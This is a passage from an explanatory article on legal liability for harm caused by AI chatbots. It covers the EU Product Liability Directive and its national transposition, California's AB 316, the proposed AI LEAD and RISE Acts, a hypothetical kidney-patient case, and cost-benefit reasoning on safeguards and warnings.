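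| The product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use and caused the harm | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | The defect caused the harm |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or a causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The last row is likely to matter most for AI. Under the recitals, a claimant doesn't have to explain how an AI system works to show that proof is excessively difficult. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence.

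In *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), the law firm Reed Smith expects the disclosure rules to make a large difference in countries whose courts have traditionally ordered little disclosure. It also warns that communications with in-house lawyers are not privileged in many member states. A developer could therefore have to disclose an internal memo on why it banned medical use to an injured patient's lawyers.

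### Which countries have passed the law

An EU directive takes effect through national laws, and all 27 member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass them. Germany's parliament adopted its law on 8 October 2026 and published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky.

| Status | Countries |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Hungary, Croatia, Lithuania, Germany |
| Draft law prepared by late summer | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
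| First steps by late summer | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress by late summer | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

The table probably understates progress, because Slovakia and the Netherlands expected to adopt their laws in the autumn. Austria's justice ministry sent a draft to parliament in October, but the government had not introduced a bill by 4 December.

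In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. Courts there must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows, and the injured person may be able to claim compensation from the state.

National laws should be nearly identical, because the directive forbids stricter or weaker rules unless it provides otherwise. Some differences are still appearing. For example, Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which could make that presumption easier to obtain.

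### How to date a model that keeps changing

The old rules continue to apply to products placed on the market before 9 December 2026. Placing on the market means making a product available in the EU for the first time, so the routine updates a developer may make every few weeks probably don't bring an older chatbot under the new rules.

A substantial modification may do so. Safety law sometimes defines what counts as substantial. Where it doesn't, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment didn't foresee, and must also create a hazard, change the nature of a hazard or increase the risk. According to DataGuidance, a substantially modified product counts as made available at the time of the modification, even if the change results from an AI system's continuous learning.

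| What happens | Rules that probably apply |
|---|---|
| A chatbot launched in October 2026 gets a minor fix in January 2027 | Old |
| The same chatbot starts suggesting drug doses in 2027, which its maker had not foreseen and which creates a new danger | New |
| A developer releases a new model in 2027 as a separate product | New |
| A start-up launches an app in 2027 on a model from 2025 | New for the app, unclear for the model |

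The hardest case arises when a developer replaces the model behind a chatbot but keeps the chatbot's name and appearance. The developer could call this an update, while an injured user could call it a new product. The user would have the stronger argument if the developer had announced the new model as a major advance.

The manufacturer of a product covered by the new rules can't escape liability by showing that the defect arose after launch if the cause was within its control, such as its own software update or its failure to supply an update needed for safety. People have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. Claims normally expire ten years after the product reached the market, but a substantial modification restarts that period.

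### A kidney patient and a health app

Suppose that in February 2027 a German start-up launches an app that answers kidney patients' questions about food and medicine. The app uses a new model from an American developer, whose terms forbid medical use. It tells a man with failing kidneys that he can safely use a salt substitute made of potassium chloride. He uses it, and potassium builds up in his blood and disturbs his heart rhythm. This costs him €60,000 in treatment and lost earnings.

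Blaming the model for the mistake would not help the start-up, because a manufacturer is also liable for defective components that it builds into its product. A court would consider a line in the app that tells users to consult a doctor, but the start-up sells the app specifically to people with kidney disease, who can reasonably expect it to get potassium right. If the app needed approval as a medical device and had none, the court may presume that it was defective.

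Another defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Reed Smith reports that Finland excludes this defence, while Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering. It would probably fail here, because researchers have been writing about hallucinations for years. The start-up would do better to challenge causation. If the man had already been using the salt substitute for months and would have carried on anyway, the answer may not have caused the harm.

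The developer has better arguments. It supplied a general model, told the start-up not to use it for medicine and sold nothing to the patient. It could argue that nobody is entitled to expect medical safety from a component whose maker has excluded medical use. Component makers are also not liable if they prove that the defect is attributable to the design of the finished product. A careful start-up would have checked answers about food against a database of potassium content.

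The patient's lawyers would reply that medical use was foreseeable and that the developer could see it happening. If disclosure shows that thousands of the app's requests mentioned kidney disease and the developer kept supplying the model, a court may give the ban little weight. The lawyers could also ask the developer's own chatbot the man's question. If it gives the same wrong answer, the developer will find it harder to blame the app's design.

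Article 15 prevents either company from using any contract term to limit or exclude its liability to the patient, including a "sole risk" clause that he accepted when he installed the app. The developer can still use its ban to help show that its model was not defective, but the ban does not excuse the developer if the model was defective.

If both the app and the model are defective, the patient can claim the full amount from either company. A court may reduce the award for his own fault but not for a third party's. If the court takes off 20% because he ignored the advice to consult a doctor, each company could owe him all of the remaining €48,000, although he can collect it only once. The developer would have to pay all of it if the start-up were insolvent.

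Article 15 protects only the injured person, so liability caps and indemnities can still determine how the companies share the loss, subject to national law. The ban may be most useful to the developer here, because the developer can try to recover the money from the start-up for breaking the terms, if the start-up can pay.

### California's AB 316

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). The definition of AI in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* covers systems with varying degrees of autonomy, so the rule applies to both chatbots and agents that file court papers.

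Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, argued that AI had already coaxed children into self-harm and that someone should be accountable (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025).

If the kidney patient lived in California, AB 316 would bar both companies from arguing that nobody was responsible because the model had acted on its own. They could still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or blame someone else, so the developer could point out that the start-up broke its terms. OpenAI can also argue misuse in the suits over suicides, since AB 316 doesn't mention that defence.

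Baker Botts, a law firm, describes the prohibition as narrow. The prohibition may not change many outcomes, because the autonomy defence was already weak. The tribunal in *Moffatt* rejected a very similar defence from Air Canada without needing a statute.

### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill, the US Senate's *To establish legal standards for advanced artificial intelligence products* (2025), would create a federal right to sue over harm from AI systems. A developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings or breaking an express promise about the product. It would also be strictly liable if a system was unreasonably dangerous "when used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner".

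Design and warnings are separate grounds for liability, so an adequate warning would not by itself defeat a design claim. The injured person would normally have to show that the developer could have used a reasonable alternative design. A developer would not have to warn about obvious risks, but the court would presume that a risk was not obvious to anyone under 18.

A deployer would be liable as if it were the developer if it substantially modified the system, or if it caused the harm by intentionally misusing the system contrary to its intended use. A developer's restrictions would therefore have some legal effect. The start-up that made the kidney app knew that the terms forbade medical use, so the patient could sue it for intentional misuse. But that misuse was foreseeable, so he could also sue the developer despite the ban.

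If a developer didn't specify an intended use, a court would infer one from the market it targeted and how it distributed the system. The court could dismiss the case against a deployer with no independent liability if the developer was in court and able to pay. If the developer was insolvent or out of reach, the deployer could have to pay instead.

The bill would also make contract terms unenforceable if they waive rights, rule out a forum or procedure, or unreasonably limit a company's liability. This would apply both to contracts between developers and deployers and to the terms that users accept. It would threaten the $100 caps and arbitration clauses in chatbots' consumer terms. It could also threaten the cap of one year's fees that limited the developer's payment to $30,000 in the $3 million hospital case.

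Durbin argued that AI companies had designed their products to protect profits instead of users, and that letting victims sue would change this (Office of Senator Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). The bill was still with the Senate Judiciary Committee in June 2026 (PolicySoup, *AI LEAD Act*). If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

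### The RISE Act

US Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed almost the opposite. Her *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, would make developers immune from claims over a model's errors when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the model to serve a client.

To receive this immunity, the developer would have to publish a model card and the instructions that shape the model's behaviour, including its hidden system prompt. It could withhold trade secrets unrelated to safety if it gave written reasons. It would also have to tell professionals clearly about the model's known limitations, the ways it fails and the fields it suits. It would have 30 days to update these documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new type of failure.

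If a doctor used a documented model and prescribed the wrong dose, the patient could sue the doctor but not the developer, unless the developer had been reckless or worse. The bill would override state injury law to this extent. It would not protect the developer of the kidney app's model, because the patient used the app without a professional.

The bill defines a professional as someone who "exercises independent professional judgment" when using AI, so a developer's immunity could depend on how carefully the professional worked. If a doctor approved 40 prescriptions in ten minutes without reading them, the patient's lawyer could argue that the doctor had exercised no judgment and that the immunity therefore didn't apply.

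The RISE Act was supposed to take effect on 1 December 2025, but Congress had not passed it by then. Like the AI LEAD Act, it will lapse when this Congress ends unless it becomes law first.

### Federal law and the states

Senate negotiators were working on a broader bill in September 2026. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that it would impose a duty of care on AI firms, override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

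The effect on injured people would depend on how the override was worded. A bill that displaced only state statutes about AI might remove AB 316 but leave the kidney patient's ordinary injury claim intact. If the bill also displaced injury law, and only the government could enforce the new duty of care, he might have nobody to sue. The AI LEAD Act would override state law only where the two conflict, and would let states provide stronger protections.

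In October a House Democrat circulated a draft that would make it easier for injured people to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

### What a precaution costs and what it prevents

American judges often explain negligence by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. The best-known version comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), in which a barge broke loose in New York harbour while the man who should have been looking after it was ashore. Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner is negligent for omitting a precaution if

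B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of an accident without it and L the loss if the accident happens. If a precaution would prevent only some accidents, the comparison is between its cost and the harm it would actually prevent.

Suppose wrong medical answers from a chatbot cause expected harm of $20 million a year. A warning costs $50,000 a year and prevents 2% of the harm, or $400,000. A safeguard that checks answers about drugs against a database costs $2 million a year and prevents half of whatever harm remains.

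| Precautions | Cost a year | Expected harm a year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $20 million | $20 million |
| Warning only | $50,000 | $19.6 million | $19.65 million |
| Safeguard only | $2 million | $10 million | $12 million |
| Both | $2.05 million | $9.8 million | $11.85 million |

Both precautions are justified. Even with the warning in place, the safeguard prevents $9.8 million of harm at a cost of $2 million, so the warning does not excuse omitting the safeguard. The safeguard would stop being worth its cost only if the warning prevented 80% of the harm, and the experiments on disclaimers give little reason to expect a reduction close to that.

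If courts accepted the warning as a complete defence and the developer left out the safeguard, patients would bear that $9.8 million of harm.

The calculation has to include the safeguard's side effects. If the safeguard also blocked correct answers worth $8 million a year to users, its total cost would be $10 million, slightly more than the harm it prevents. Courts would find the value of those answers hard to measure because people who get good advice don't sue.

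A developer that takes both precautions is not negligent by this test, so injured people would bear the remaining $9.8 million. Under strict liability, the developer would pay for whatever part of that harm came from defects. It would still have reason to take both precautions, because the total is lowest with both. The developer, rather than a court, would have to work out what the precautions are worth.

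### Who should bear the loss

The first argument for relying on restrictions is that the deployer knows the patient better than the developer does. According to the findings in the RISE Act, professionals also already have a duty to understand the tools they use, and developers should give them the information to do so. On this view, a developer that clearly states what its model can't do has met its responsibility, and a hospital that ignores the statement should be liable.

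This argument is convincing for a hospital that has pharmacists and time to check. It doesn't apply to someone who asks a chatbot about her own tablets, because there is no deployer between her and the developer. A deployer's greater knowledge of the patient is a reason to make it share the loss, but it doesn't justify letting the developer pay nothing for a fault that only the developer could fix.

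Liability may also make developers withdraw useful advice. A developer might earn $20 a month from someone whose life its chatbot helps to save, but owe millions to someone it injures. The cheapest response might be to refuse every medical question, including those from people who live far from a hospital. Several manufacturers of American vaccines similarly stopped production in the 1980s as lawsuits increased.

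Stanciuc reports that Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member of the European Parliament, made a broader version of this argument in October 2026, saying that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules. But most of the Act concerns what companies must do before anyone is hurt, and it gives an injured patient no right to compensation.

The fear of withdrawal is reasonable, though nobody yet knows how large the effect will be. The directive doesn't require perfect answers, and a better model released later doesn't by itself make an earlier one defective. Developers could also restrict only some answers, for instance by allowing explanations of what potassium does but not approval of a salt substitute for a kidney patient. By 9 December 2030, the Commission must report on the directive's costs and benefits, including whether companies can get insurance.

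Supporters of overriding the restrictions reply that developers control the design and can see patterns across many customers. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 questions. A clinic that asks 2,000 questions a year would see that answer about once every five years and might dismiss it as a fluke. Across 500 such clinics, the model would give it about 100 times a year. Liability for damages would give the developer a reason to look for the error.

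However, the developer has the 100 answers but may not know they are wrong. Some customers forbid the developer to keep or read their data, often to protect patient privacy. This argument for liability is therefore strongest where the developer has received reports of an error or could have found it with an ordinary test. A law could require deployers to report serious errors, which would make it fairer to hold developers responsible for patterns of error.

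Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which the manufacturer has to pay. The comparison works well for a chatbot that encourages a child to harm himself, but less well for a general model. An exploding charger is dangerous whatever people charge with it, while a model that gives a made-up dose may still be good for writing novels. The directive partly deals with this by judging a product on its foreseeable uses, though for a general chatbot those include almost everything.

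Lawmakers could also compensate injured people without requiring proof of fault. Congress did this in 1986 in response to the vaccine lawsuits, creating a fund financed by a tax that is now 75 cents per dose for each disease a vaccine prevents. The directive allows member states to use similar schemes when nobody is liable or the liable company is insolvent. A fund financed by a levy on chatbot subscriptions could pay patients faster than a lawsuit would. But a flat rate would charge a developer that skipped the $2 million safeguard no more than one that built it.
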